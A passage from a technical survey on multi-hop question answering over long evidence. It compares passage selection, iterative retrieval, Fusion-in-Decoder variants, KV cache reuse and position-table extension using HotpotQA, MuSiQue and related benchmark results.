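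On the development questions of the distractor setting, Quark reached an answer F1 of 81.21 and a joint F1 of 72.26. The large Longformer model, with a much longer input, scored almost the same on the test questions. Quark's five highest-scoring sentences included all the annotated support for 90% of questions. To reach the same coverage, a perfect scorer would need three sentences, while a BERT-Base scorer needed ten without reading the surrounding paragraph and six with it.

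Quark beat Min and colleagues' reader, which takes each paragraph separately, by 14 points of answer F1, but Groeneveld and colleagues attribute most of that lead to a larger BERT. With models of the same size, the lead was 2 points, so the 14-point lead overstates the benefit of combining evidence. They conclude that finding the evidence in HotpotQA is not really a multi-hop problem, and they recommend other datasets for testing more complex methods.

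### Why the second hop scores low

Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, examined what goes wrong when software compares each passage with the question alone. One HotpotQA question asks what government job was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The film's paragraph is easy to find because the question names the film, but the answer, Chief of Protocol, is in the paragraph about Shirley Temple, whom the question never names.

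Kumar scored paragraphs by embedding similarity, which compares a vector for the question with a vector for the paragraph. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a supporting paragraph scores higher than a distractor, separately for supporting paragraphs that contain the answer and those that only lead to it.

| Question type | Paragraph without the answer | Paragraph with the answer |
|---|---|---|
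| HotpotQA, bridge | 0.927 | 0.796 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, compositional (a chain) | 0.979 | 0.708 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, comparison | 0.976 | 0.974 |

The gap disappears on comparison questions, which name both subjects. On MuSiQue, the AUC for all supporting paragraphs fell from 0.819 on two-hop questions to 0.677 on four-hop ones, as expected if the question contains less information about each further hop.

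Evidence for later hops is much easier to find when paragraphs are scored against the sub-question for that hop instead of the original question. Kumar tested this on MuSiQue with an entailment model, which estimates whether a text supports a statement. When the statement was made from the original question, the AUC for finding a later hop's paragraph was 0.546, close to chance. When it was made from the hop's sub-question, with the earlier answers filled in, the AUC was 0.840. The sub-questions came from MuSiQue's annotations, so a working system would do worse. Sub-questions written by a 7-billion-parameter model gave an AUC of 0.637 when the model could read the best retrieved paragraph and only 0.533 when it could not, because it needed evidence from the first hop to write a useful sub-question for the second.

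Filtering passages one at a time can be worse than not filtering. Kumar gave a small reader either five retrieved paragraphs or only those that passed the entailment test. The filter lowered exact match by 13.4 points on HotpotQA, 6.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 11.2 on two-hop MuSiQue questions, because it let through only 35% to 46% of the supporting paragraphs.

Quark also scores sentences one at a time, yet it does well. Unlike Kumar's scorers, it trained on about 90,000 labeled HotpotQA questions, so it could learn what second-hop sentences look like. HotpotQA questions also often contain clues to the second hop. For example, the Quality Cafe question mentions a director and a 2003 film, and the sentence about *Old School* contains "2003", "film" and "directed".

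### Scoring, rescoring and repeating

CogLTX, the method that Ding and colleagues designed for long texts, uses the evidence found so far to look for more. It has two BERT models, a judge that selects text and a reasoner that answers. On the Quality Cafe question, whose evidence forms 41 blocks, it works as follows:

1. The judge reads the question with each block in turn and scores every token for relevance. A block's score is the average over its tokens.
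2. The software puts the highest-scoring blocks into one input, in their original order, until the input is full. Seven blocks fit here. They include the first block, which says that two former places in Los Angeles were called Quality Cafe, and the ninth, which lists the films shot at the diner.
3. The judge reads the question and all seven blocks together and scores them again. The ninth block gets 0.91 and the first 0.84, while the other five get between 0.32 and 0.78.
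4. The software keeps the two best blocks and discards the rest.
5. The judge repeats the search with the question and the two kept blocks as its starting point. The title *Old School* is now in its input, which helps it find the last block, where Todd Phillips's name appears.
6. The reasoner reads the question and the final selection in one pass and marks the answer.

The second scoring is needed because the first scores come from separate runs and are not reliably comparable. Answers from different windows have the same problem. A block kept in one round can still be dropped later if new evidence makes it look irrelevant.

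The table shows HotpotQA development scores in the distractor setting. The sliding-window systems have the lowest and highest scores of the seven systems that Ding and colleagues list.

| System | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, weakest | 69.76 | 80.74 | 58.23 |
| Sliding window, strongest (BERT-Large) | 76.36 | 85.60 | 67.92 |
| CogLTX | 78.72 | 85.78 | 69.21 |
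| CogLTX without repeated steps | 75.39 | 83.10 | 65.35 |
| CogLTX without joint rescoring | 74.99 | 47.37 | 37.74 |
| Quark | 81.21 | 86.97 | 72.26 |

Repeating the search adds 3.9 points of joint F1. Ding and colleagues suggest that the gain is modest because many HotpotQA questions are already similar enough to the second-hop sentence for a search to find it directly, which agrees with Quark's results. Removing joint rescoring mostly hurts the choice of supporting sentences, and answer F1 falls by less than 4 points. Quark and CogLTX also differ in their models and training, so Quark's lead can't be attributed to its method alone.

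CogLTX also helps when a question doesn't need several passages. On NewsQA, a set of questions about long news articles, a base-size CogLTX scored 70.1 F1, against 66.3 for the larger RoBERTa with a sliding window. Its memory use in training does not grow with text length, and its running time grows linearly. However, it has to score every block, and a block can contain a pronoun without the name it refers to. For HotpotQA, Ding and colleagues reduced that problem by putting the subject's name in front of each sentence.

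### Searching again after each hop

CogLTX assumes that the evidence is already in the supplied text. When a system has to search a whole encyclopedia, the first search may not return the passage needed for the second hop. *Baleen* (Khattab, Potts and Zaharia, 2021) therefore searches once per hop and adds a few sentences from the results to the next query, a method called condensed retrieval.

One of their example claims is that an unnamed player, the MVP of a game Red Flaherty umpired, entered the Baseball Hall of Fame. The first search finds Flaherty's page, and the system adds to the query the fact that he umpired in the World Series of 1955, 1958, 1965 and 1970. The second search can now find the page on the 1965 World Series, which lists Sandy Koufax as MVP. The third finds Koufax's page, which records his election to the Hall of Fame. The reader gets the claim and the three short facts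 instead of three whole pages.

After each search, one model scores the sentences in each retrieved passage. A second model then scores the best ones together, which serves the same purpose as CogLTX's rescoring, and keeps those with a positive score. The kept sentences go into the query for the next hop.

When Baleen searched all of Wikipedia for evidence to answer HotpotQA questions, its top 20 passages included both supporting passages for 93.3% of questions. Khattab and colleagues concluded that HotpotQA left almost no room to measure further improvement in retrieval, so they turned to HoVer, a set of claims that each take two to four Wikipedia pages to check. The table shows how often the top 100 passages included every page needed for a supported claim.

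| System | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, one search | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Baleen, with the top passage added to the query | 98.7% | 93.0% | 80.0% |
| Baleen, with condensed facts added | 97.7% | 93.1% | 85.1% |
| Both versions of Baleen combined | 99.2% | 94.4% | 90.0% |

Condensing makes no difference at two or three hops and helps at four, where whole passages would make the query long and noisy. The combined version does best, so each approach finds pages that the other misses. Baleen needs sentence-level labels for training, and Khattab and colleagues acknowledge that extracting sentences can lose context.

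### Models that search while they answer

Later systems let a language model write the queries. IRCoT, from 2023, uses each new sentence of the model's reasoning as the next query, while ReAct alternates between written reasoning and search commands. In 2025, researchers began using reinforcement learning to train models to search, rewarding behavior that leads to correct answers. *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares two examples, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher. Small models trained this way still get most multi-hop questions wrong. The best 3-billion-parameter model in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) averaged 38.3% across HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and a fourth multi-hop set.

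Repeated searching brings the length problem back. *WFM* (2026) describes a typical loop in which the software adds each round's passages to the earlier ones, and the model writes an answer and a follow-up query until it signals that it is finished or runs out of rounds. Six searches with ten results each can return 60 passages, so the system needs a way to choose which ones reach the final reader. *T-Search* (2026) describes a system of the same name that only finds and selects passages. It searches for a limited number of rounds and returns a ranked list of passages, each with a one-line reason, for a separate model to read.

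Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DetouR*, separate the two ways in which such a system can lose a hop:

$$\Pr[\text{all support read}] = \Pr[\text{all support found}] \times \Pr[\text{all support kept} \mid \text{all support found}]$$

The left side is complete-support recall for the reader's input. More searching can only raise the first factor on the right, but it can lower the second. Chen and colleagues gave the final reader ten passages of up to 600 characters each and merged the results with reciprocal rank fusion, a common method that scores a passage by summing 1/(59 + rank) over the lists in which it appears. This favors passages that appear in several lists. For example, a passage ranked tenth in two lists gets 0.029, while one ranked first in a single list gets 0.017.

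Search agents often repeat their queries. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 28% of follow-up queries nearly duplicated an earlier one, and 87% of the passages they returned were already in the pool. With IRCoT, the share of questions with complete support peaked after two or three searches and then fell by 10.9 points. When Chen and colleagues left out the results of near-duplicate queries, the share fell by only 0.3 points.

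In one example, the question is where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. The first search returns her page, which links to Thomas Lincoln's, but the agent then looks up Joseph Hanks. Even if a search finds Thomas Lincoln's page, it appears in the results of only one search, so rank fusion drops it. Chen and colleagues' system, DetouR, replaces near-duplicate queries with searches for pages that the retrieved pages link to. It also ranks passages partly by their links to pages named in the question.

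Averaged over four search agents, the method raised the share of 2WikiMultihopQA questions with complete support from 59.3% to 70.4%, and exact match from 31.6% to 35.6%, compared with a simpler merge that takes passages from each list in turn. That simpler merge already did better than rank fusion. On HotpotQA, complete support rose from 60.2% to 70.4%, but exact match rose only 1.4 points. The method depends on links between pages, and it helped little on live web search, where results rarely keep those links.

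An 8-billion-parameter reranker could not replace the links on 2WikiMultihopQA. It showed the bias Kumar measured, dropping nearly a fifth of the retrieved supporting pages that the question did not name. *BridgeRAG* (2026) addresses this bias without links by scoring each candidate against both the question and the first passage found.

### When a shorter input is worth a lost hop

A selector's mistakes limit what any reader can do. To test how much a better selector helps, Liao and colleagues trained a cross-encoder on 5,000 questions from each dataset, labeling a passage positive if the annotations listed it as support, and used it to choose five passages. On MuSiQue, complete-support recall rose from 0.313 with the off-the-shelf cross-encoder to 0.688. The reader's F1 rose from 0.436 to 0.596, compared with 0.568 for a reader given all 20 passages. The average prompt shrank from 2,465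 tokens to 772.

Five well-chosen passages scored higher than all 20, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.001 to +0.056, so it is safer to conclude that they matched the full set. The trained ranker still scores each passage separately, and it left out a supporting passage for 31% of the questions.

Whether selection pays depends on two effects. Dropping distractors raises F1 by some amount *g* when all the support survives, and losing a hop lowers it by some amount *l*. If *r* is complete-support recall, the average change is

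$$r\,g - (1 - r)\,l$$

which is positive only when *r* exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). The table applies this to Liao and colleagues' results with five passages. The changes are relative to a reader with the full evidence set.

| Dataset and ranker | Change, support complete | Change, support incomplete | Recall needed to break even | Actual recall | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, off the shelf | +0.065 | −0.222 | 77.4% | 31.3% | −0.132 |
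| MuSiQue, trained | +0.121 | −0.179 | 59.7% | 68.8% | +0.028 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, off the shelf | +0.014 | −0.280 | 95.2% | 59.7% | −0.104 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, trained | +0.018 | −0.395 | 95.6% | 95.9% | +0.001 |
| HotpotQA, trained | +0.002 | −0.408 | 99.5% | 94.8% | −0.019 |

On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, the reader handles ten passages well, so removing five gains almost nothing and the ranker has to be nearly perfect to break even. MuSiQue has 15 passages to remove, so shortening helps more and the ranker can make more mistakes and still break even. The break-even point depends on the ranker as well as the dataset, because a better ranker changes which questions end up in each group.

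Keeping more passages helps compensate for a weak ranker. With BM25 on MuSiQue, readers scored 0.377 with five passages, 0.472 with ten, and 0.562 with the full set. Other readers also score lower when selection is weak. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reports F1 scores on 2WikiMultihopQA for three models, which ranged from 0.537 to 0.560 with the full context and from 0.378 to 0.400 with passages chosen by word matching.

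All these comparisons assume a reader with room for nearly all the passages. A 512-token reader has to leave some out anyway, so choosing them with even a mediocre ranker is better than cutting arbitrarily.

### Deleting or rewriting text

A selector can also shorten the passages themselves. LLMLingua-2 (2024) scores every word without using the question and deletes the least important ones. The earlier LongLLMLingua does use the question. Like passage selection, this compression can lose a hop. *TopoCompress* (2026) gives a MuSiQue example in which text outside the evidence chain scored high for relevance to the question, while a needed passage scored too low to keep. Spreading the scores along links between related pieces of text raised that passage to seventh place, high enough to be kept.

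Compression becomes riskier when software reuses the shortened text. A program that calls a model many times often carries its notes from one call to the next and compacts them to save space. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects answers to later questions. The study used 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a dataset whose questions draw on several sentences. Only the first question about each paragraph was known when the software compacted the text.

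OpenAI's gpt-6-luna estimated whether each sentence was necessary for the known question, and the software kept those judged most necessary, about a quarter of the text. Compared with deleting sentences at random, this raised accuracy by 11.4 points on the known question and changed it by −0.4 points on later questions, which is indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy rose 4.3 points on later questions that shared evidence with the known one and fell 2.9 points on the rest.

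One paragraph is about the poet Pushkin. The known question asks whether he was a published and recognized author, so the software kept the two sentences about his early success. A later question asks what happened to him in 1820. The software had removed the sentence about his transfer from the capital, and the probability the reader gave the correct answer fell from 0.99 with the full paragraph to 0.00.

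Deleting words worked better on these texts. At the same length, LLMLingua-2 beat random sentence deletion by 12.5 points on the later questions. It mostly drops words such as "the" and "of", so it kept 48% of the content words in the evidence, compared with 26% for random deletion. Summaries that a language model wrote to help with unknown later questions beat random deletion by 7.6 and 10.9 points for two models, but did not match LLMLingua-2. Summaries written for the known question were almost as useful as the full text for answering it, but were no better than random deletion, or worse, for answering the later ones.

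The ranking of methods changed with the material. Yao and colleagues also used recordings of an AI agent serving retail customers, where later steps need exact order numbers and product codes. On these recordings, keeping whole items chosen for the current step beat random deletion by 22.3 points, while LLMLingua-2 showed no reliable gain. Losing a few characters makes a code useless, but a sentence is usually still clear without its small words.

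The same problem can arise within a single multi-hop question. A search agent that compacts its notes after the first hop, before writing the second query, may delete the name that query needs. Yao and colleagues did not test this case, but their results suggest keeping the original passages where the software can reread them. This helps only if the software can detect when it needs to reread. On MultiRC, their reader could return to the full paragraph for the quarter of later questions that it rated hardest to answer from the shortened text. Accuracy rose from 67% to 74%, still well below the 89% it reached with the full text for every question.

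## Encoding passages separately and combining them later

Fusion-in-Decoder keeps every passage and combines them before the reader starts generating an answer. By contrast, a selector can drop a passage the reader needs, and the overlapping-window method combines only the finished answers from each window. Fusion-in-Decoder requires a reader with a separate encoder and decoder, such as T5 or BART.

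### Fusion-in-Decoder

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, introduced the method with T5 as the reader. It has four steps:

1. Pair each passage with the question and the title of its page, and put the labels "question:", "title:" and "context:" in front of the three parts.
2. Run the encoder on each pair alone. Each token attends only to the question, the title and its own passage, and the encoder returns one vector per token.
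3. Join the vectors from all the pairs into one long sequence.
4. Run the decoder, which attends to the whole sequence as it writes each token of the answer.

When passages are encoded separately, the encoder's input limit applies to each passage instead of the whole evidence set, so no passage is truncated because it comes last. The decoder has no position table for the encoded tokens, so only memory and time limit their number. Izacard and Grave used 100 passages, each cut at 250 tokens, for a total of up to 25,000. Every question-passage pair starts at the same position, so shuffling the passages doesn't change the answer, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out.

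For *m* passages of *L* tokens, the encoder computes about *mL*² attention scores per head and layer if it reads the passages separately, and (*mL*)² if it reads them as one input. Separate encoding therefore reduces the number of scores by a factor of *m*, or slightly less when the question is repeated with each passage. For ten passages of 200 tokens, the encoder computes 400,000 scores instead of 4,000,000, and adding a 20-token question to each passage raises the 400,000 to 484,000. The decoder computes one score per encoded token for each token it writes, so a ten-token answer over 2,200 encoded tokens adds another 22,000.

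Izacard and Grave found that exact match rose by 3.5 points on Natural Questions (questions from Google searches) and by 6 points on TriviaQA as the number of passages grew from 10 to 100. Readers that mark answer spans in the text usually stop improving at 10 to 20 passages. But the model has to be trained on as many passages as it will read in use. A model trained on five passages per question and tested on 100 scored 37.8 on Natural Questions, against 46.5 for a model trained on 100. The method makes long evidence feasible but still takes a lot of compute, with training on 100 passages taking 425 GPU-hours.

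Encoding passages separately also works on single documents that would otherwise lose their later pages. Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020), in *FiD-Ex*, compared a T5 reader limited to the first 512 tokens with one that encoded 6 or 10 chunks of that length. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 74.1% on reports of medical trials, which average 4,658 tokens, and from 89.0% to 97.0% on film reviews, though that test set has only 200 reviews. It rose by less than a point on yes/no questions about long Wikipedia passages.

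### What only the decoder can connect

The encoder never processes two passages together. In the Quality Cafe question, it reads the *Old School* passage without the diner's passage. As with overlapping windows, nothing in the vectors for "Todd Phillips" links his film to the diner. The decoder has to match film titles across passages using only its own layers.

Ivgi, Shaham and Berant (2022), in *Efficient Long-Text Understanding with Short-Text Models*, tested whether a decoder can combine information from separately encoded chunks of a document. Their method, SLED, applies Fusion-in-Decoder to continuous text. It cuts a document into overlapping chunks, puts the question in front of each, and encodes them separately. It then passes the decoder only the vectors from the middle of each chunk, where tokens have context on both sides.

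In the first test of SLED, each SQuAD paragraph was placed among nine unrelated ones. SLED, built on BART-Base, scored 87.6 F1, compared with 88.1 for a BART-Base that received only the right paragraph. The decoder could therefore find one relevant paragraph among ten. However, random paragraphs are easier to rule out than HotpotQA's distractors.

The second test used only the two supporting paragraphs of each HotpotQA question, with chunks of 128 tokens so that the two facts would fall in different chunks. SLED scored 76.5, and BART-Base with full attention over both paragraphs scored 78.6. SLED also clearly beat a BART that received only the paragraph with the answer, so the shortcuts in HotpotQA can't explain the whole result. A decoder can evidently connect two separately encoded passages and lose only about two points, at least when there are no distractors.

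Scores dropped sharply when Ivgi and colleagues encoded the chunks without the question, and also when they shrank the chunks to one token, which left the decoder to relate the tokens to each other. Withholding the question's vectors from the decoder made almost no difference. The encoder therefore does much of the relating of each passage to the question, and the decoder mainly combines the results.

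Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, observe that Fusion-in-Decoder's success on single-hop questions does not carry over to multi-hop ones. Their Fusion-in-Decoder reader, based on T5-Large, scored 77.8 F1 on HotpotQA when it read all ten paragraphs. Quark scored 81.2, although it read only sentences selected to fit a 512-token BERT.

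Yavuz and colleagues tried two changes. PathFiD trains the decoder to write the titles of the supporting passages and the numbers of the key sentences before the answer. This raised F1 to 78.9. PathFiD+ runs PathFiD once to find the passage that the question leads to first, then encodes that passage together with each of the others, which raised F1 to 84.2. In the Quality Cafe example, the encoder would process the diner's passage together with the *Old School* passage, so the matching titles could attend to each other.

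Encoding passages in pairs takes more computation than encoding them separately. With ten passages of 200 tokens, nine pairs need 9 × 400² = 1.44 million attention scores, about a third as many as one long input. The 5.3-point gain over PathFiD probably comes from both joint encoding and the repetition of the first passage in every pair, which gives the decoder a cue about which passage matters. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

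### Encoders that exchange information between passages

*Efficient Long Sequence Encoding via Synchronization* (Mou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents TranSync, a method that lets passages share information without encoding them together. It splits the evidence into segments and marks a few tokens in each as anchors, such as the separator after the question and the one after a document's title. In every encoder layer, the tokens first attend within their own segment, then the anchors attend to one another across segments. In the next layer, each anchor can pass what it received to the rest of its segment.

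One experiment tested readers on HotpotQA with all eight distractor passages, where the input is too long for BART's 1,024-token limit, and with only four, where it fits on average. All the readers started from BART-Large.

| Reader | F1, ten documents | F1, six documents |
|---|---|---|
| BART, cut at 1,024 tokens | 54.9 | 70.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| TranSync | 70.3 | 72.6 |

The table is one of the clearest measurements of truncation on a multi-hop dataset. Adding four distractors lowered Fusion-in-Decoder's score by 2 points and lowered the score of BART, which truncates its input, by 15. Extra distractors make the task harder for both readers, so truncation probably accounts for most of the 13-point difference. When the evidence fits in its input, BART is nearly as good as Fusion-in-Decoder.

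TranSync itself adds only about a point, far less than pairing adds for PathFiD+. An anchor carries a single vector between segments, while pairing gives the encoder the full text of both passages. Mou and colleagues also trained without the supporting-evidence labels that PathFiD uses.

*FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) drops the decoder. It extends an encoder with global representations that let tokens in different passages attend to one another, and it selects the answer from the text. The model beat the previous best exact-match score on Natural Questions by 2.5 points with a quarter of the parameters. Natural Questions is a single-hop benchmark, so the score is weak evidence about multi-hop reasoning.

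*Open Question Answering over Tables and Text* (Chen, Chang et al., 2020) compares joint and separate reading as the evidence grows. Questions in its dataset, OTT-QA, usually require combining a Wikipedia table with one or two text passages. A search returns blocks, each of which can hold a table row and passages about the things named in it. The single-block reader is a BERT model that reads up to 512 tokens at a time and returns its most confident answer. The cross-block reader uses sparse attention to read 4,096 tokens at once, or roughly 15 blocks.

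With a budget of about 400 tokens of evidence, the two readers scored about the same. As the budget grew towards 4,096, the cross-block reader improved and the single-block reader got worse, even though a larger budget was more likely to include the evidence needed to answer. On the test set, with blocks that combined tables and text, exact match was 27.2% for the cross-block reader and 13.4% for the single-block reader. With tables and passages retrieved separately, the scores were 16.9% and 9.6%.

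Part of that gap may come from the old problem of comparing scores from separate runs. Shared normalization might have prevented some of the single-block reader's decline, but Chen and colleagues did not test it or Fusion-in-Decoder, which joins the blocks before answering. They objected that Fusion-in-Decoder is slow, since a decoder that attends to tens of thousands of vectors for each token it writes can be ten times slower.

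A hierarchical encoder, which passes just one vector per paragraph to a second network, can be enough for classification. For the legal benchmark *LexGLUE*, Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on each paragraph of a court case and fed the paragraph vectors to a small two-layer transformer. This covers 64 paragraphs of 128 tokens, or 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for plain BERT. On development data, macro-F1 (the average F1 over the possible labels) rose by 10.2 and 7.5 points on two tasks about human rights cases and by 4.9 points on classifying US Supreme Court opinions by topic. Earlier runs gave gains of 12.2, 10.6 and 3.5 points, respectively.

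Chalkidis and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the reasoning each requires. A human rights ruling depends on facts scattered through the case, while the topic of an opinion is often clear from its opening pages. A single vector per paragraph would not be enough for a reader that has to return a director's name, because the decoder or span marker needs the individual tokens.

### Storing passages as vectors

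Fusion-in-Decoder encodes each passage together with the question, so it must encode the passages again for each new question. *READONCE Transformers* (Lin, Sabharwal and Khot, 2020) encodes each document once, without a question, and stores the result. Its encoder replaces each group of *K* token vectors with their weighted average, using learned weights. A 200-token passage becomes 100 vectors when *K* is 2 and 25 when *K* is 8.

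The reader is a BART-Large with 12 encoder layers. The first six process only the question. The last six also receive the stored passage vectors, so they can relate the question to the passages and the passages to one another. Lin and colleagues trained the document encoder on simple questions about single paragraphs and froze it before turning to other tasks.

The compression lets more text fit under a given limit. Lin and colleagues showed this on NarrativeQA, using questions about plot summaries that average 669 tokens. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference answer. When they cut the reader's limit from 384 to 128 tokens, an ordinary BART's score fell from 59.1 to 38.8. ReadOnce with *K* = 8 lost only 5.2 points, because 128 tokens' worth of memory covered up to 688 tokens of text. With *K* = 2, the same memory covered only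 208 tokens, and the score fell about as steeply as BART's.

When both readers could use the whole text, however, BART scored 70.5 on NarrativeQA, while ReadOnce scored 66.7 with *K* = 2 and 55.7 with *K* = 8. Eightfold compression therefore helps only under a very tight limit.

The multi-hop results show a similar loss. On HotpotQA, with evidence that Quark had reduced to 512 tokens, BART scored 80.1 F1, and ReadOnce scored 77.2 with *K* = 2 and 70.9 with *K* = 8. Averaging presumably blurs names and dates, which makes it harder to match an entity across passages.

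Reuse saves time when many questions concern the same document. If *R* questions share a document, Lin and colleagues estimate the cost per question, relative to ordinary BART, as

$$\frac{1}{2R} + \frac{3}{4K^2}$$

NarrativeQA has about 30 questions per summary, so *K* = 2 should cut the computation to about a fifth. The measured reduction was smaller, from 5.7 seconds per training batch to 2.1, partly because the software had to load the stored vectors from disk.

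### Reusing cached passages in decoder-only models

Most large language models now have only a decoder, like GPT-2. As the model reads the prompt, the software saves every token's key and value from every layer in a KV cache, so that later tokens can attend to them. A service can reuse a saved cache when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text. Search results seldom arrive in the same combination twice, and *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites a commercial service where reuse worked for only 8% of requests.

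The alternative is to build a separate cache for each passage and join the caches when a question arrives. The question comes after the passages, so its tokens can attend to all of them, as Fusion-in-Decoder's decoder does. But the passages no longer attend to one another, and they don't attend to the question, as SLED's encoder needed them to. Each cache starts at position zero, so the software has to shift the positions before joining the caches.

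Shi and colleagues compared ways of repairing the joined caches on five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They scored each method by the share of the documents' benefit it keeps, where 0 matches answering without documents and 1 matches processing the whole prompt afresh.

| Method | What it does to the joined caches | Single-document questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position alignment | shifts positions only | 0.55 | 0.21 |
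| CacheBlend | recomputes 15% of the tokens | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| LegoLink | recomputes two tokens per passage | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| APE | adjusts attention across passages | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| KVPacket | adds a few trained tokens around each passage | 0.74 | 0.52 |

All five methods keep less of the benefit of having the documents on HotpotQA, where even the best repair loses almost half of it. Another method, KVCOMM, kept 0.999 of the benefit, but it recomputes the prompt whenever a question brings documents it hasn't processed before, and it cut the wait for the first word by only 18%. The missing attention between passages is a likely cause of the multi-hop loss but not the only one. With position alignment alone, Llama-3.1-8B kept 0.41 of the benefit on HotpotQA and Qwen3-8B kept 0.03, although both read the same passages without attention between them.

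Joining caches saves time but no space. The passages take up as many positions as they would in an ordinary prompt, so they still have to fit within the input limit. Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, avoid this by never joining them. They run one copy of the model per passage, each with the question and its own cached passage, plus one copy with no passage. For every candidate next word, the software computes a score for each passage *k*:

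$$\hat{s}_k = (1+\beta)\,s_k - \beta\,s_0 + \gamma \log r_k$$

Here *s_k* is the model's score with the passage, *s*₀ is its score without any passage, and *r_k* is the passage's relevance, between 0 and 1, according to the retriever. The first two terms favor words that the passage makes more likely. The last term penalizes low relevance. With γ = 2.5, the value Corallo and Papotti used, the penalty is 0.26 for a relevance of 0.9 and 1.73 for 0.5. The software takes the highest-scoring word across all the copies and adds it to the text that they all continue.

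In this design, evidence can pass between passages only through the words already written. For the Quality Cafe question, the copy with the diner's passage could supply "*Old School*", and the copy with the film's passage could then add the director's name. If the answer began with that name, the second copy would have no information from the diner's passage. Corallo and Papotti show a HotpotQA trace in which the model switches from the passage with the bridge entity to the passage with the answer.

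The table shows the share of answers that contained the correct string, for a 13-billion-parameter Mistral model given 90 retrieved passages.

| Input | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Best-ranked passage only | 54 | 17 |
| Joined caches, repaired with APE | 27 | 11 |
| All 90 passages in one prompt | 64 | 28 |
| One copy per passage | 66 | 34 |

Separate copies scored about the same as the full prompt on HotpotQA (64 versus 66 with Llama-3.1-8B) and somewhat better on MuSiQue. The scores are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 questions per dataset, so a two-point gap means little. APE did far worse here than in Shi and colleagues' comparison, and worse than reading a single passage, perhaps because it had to join 90 caches instead of at most 43.

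Corallo and Papotti also report that Qwen3-8B gained 5 to 8 points over the full prompt on another set of multi-hop tests. These gains are less informative about connecting passages, because the supporting passages may all have been in the same copy's cache. Each question came with its own evidence document and two documents from other questions.

In the most favorable case, the method cut the wait for the first word from 25.5 seconds to 0.14 seconds. However, the caches take much more storage than the text. The caches for 1,222 short HotpotQA passages took 11 GB with Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, the five million Wikipedia paragraphs in HotpotQA's full-wiki setting would need about 45 TB.

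## Extending the model's own input limit

Instead of slicing, selecting or separately encoding passages, a developer can raise the reader's input limit. BERT and RoBERTa were limited to 512 tokens because they had no position vector for a 513th token and because attention over much longer texts took more memory than most graphics cards had. Researchers solved these two problems separately, and a long-input reader needs both solutions.

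### Copying the position table

A simple way to give a model more positions is to reuse the position vectors it already has. RoBERTa has a table of 512 position vectors, one per row. *Longformer* (Beltagy et al.) starts from RoBERTa's weights but needs 4,096 positions, so it fills a larger table with eight copies of the original rows. Tokens 1, 513 and 1,025 therefore get the same position vector. Many attention heads in BERT-style models look mainly at neighboring tokens, so these models rely on local order, which copying preserves. Rows 700 and 701, for example, are copies of rows 188 and 189. The order breaks only where one copy ends and the next begins, because a copy of row 1 then follows row 512.

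Beltagy and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa's training task, recovering hidden tokens from the surrounding text. The score is in bits per character, and lower is better.

| Version, base size | Input length | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 512 | 1.846 |
| Longformer, random new rows | 4,096 | 10.299 |
| Longformer, copied rows | 4,096 | 1.957 |
| Copied rows, 2,000 training steps | 4,096 | 1.753 |
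| Copied rows, 65,000 training steps | 4,096 | 1.705 |
| Copied rows, training the new rows only | 4,096 | 1.850 |

With random new rows the model is useless, although all its other weights come from a well-trained network. Copying removes almost all of the damage before any training. The remaining gap of 0.11 bits also includes the effect of Longformer's sparse attention, which replaced RoBERTa's full attention at the same time. After 2,000 training steps Longformer beat RoBERTa, presumably because it had learned to use the longer context. The last row of the table supports this explanation, because the model did no better than RoBERTa when Beltagy and colleagues froze RoBERTa's weights and trained only the new positions.

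The full 65,000 training steps took about 17 billion tokens of text, but some tasks don't need that training. Beltagy and colleagues also copied BART's 1,024 position embeddings 16 times to make a summarizer that accepts 16,384 tokens, and trained it only on summarization. On scientific articles, its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference summary, was 44.4 when it read 4,096 tokens and 46.6 when it read 16,384.

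### Rotary positions

Most newer models have no position table to extend. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced rotary positions, which encode a token's position as a rotation. In every layer, the network rotates each query and key just before it computes the attention scores. It treats a query of *d* numbers as *d*/2 pairs, and each pair as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position *m*, it turns arrow *j* by the angle *mθ_j*:

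$$\begin{pmatrix} x'_{2j} \\ x'_{2j+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta_j & -\sin m\theta_j \\ \sin m\theta_j & \cos m\theta_j \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{2j} \\ x_{2j+1} \end{pmatrix}, \quad \theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d}$$

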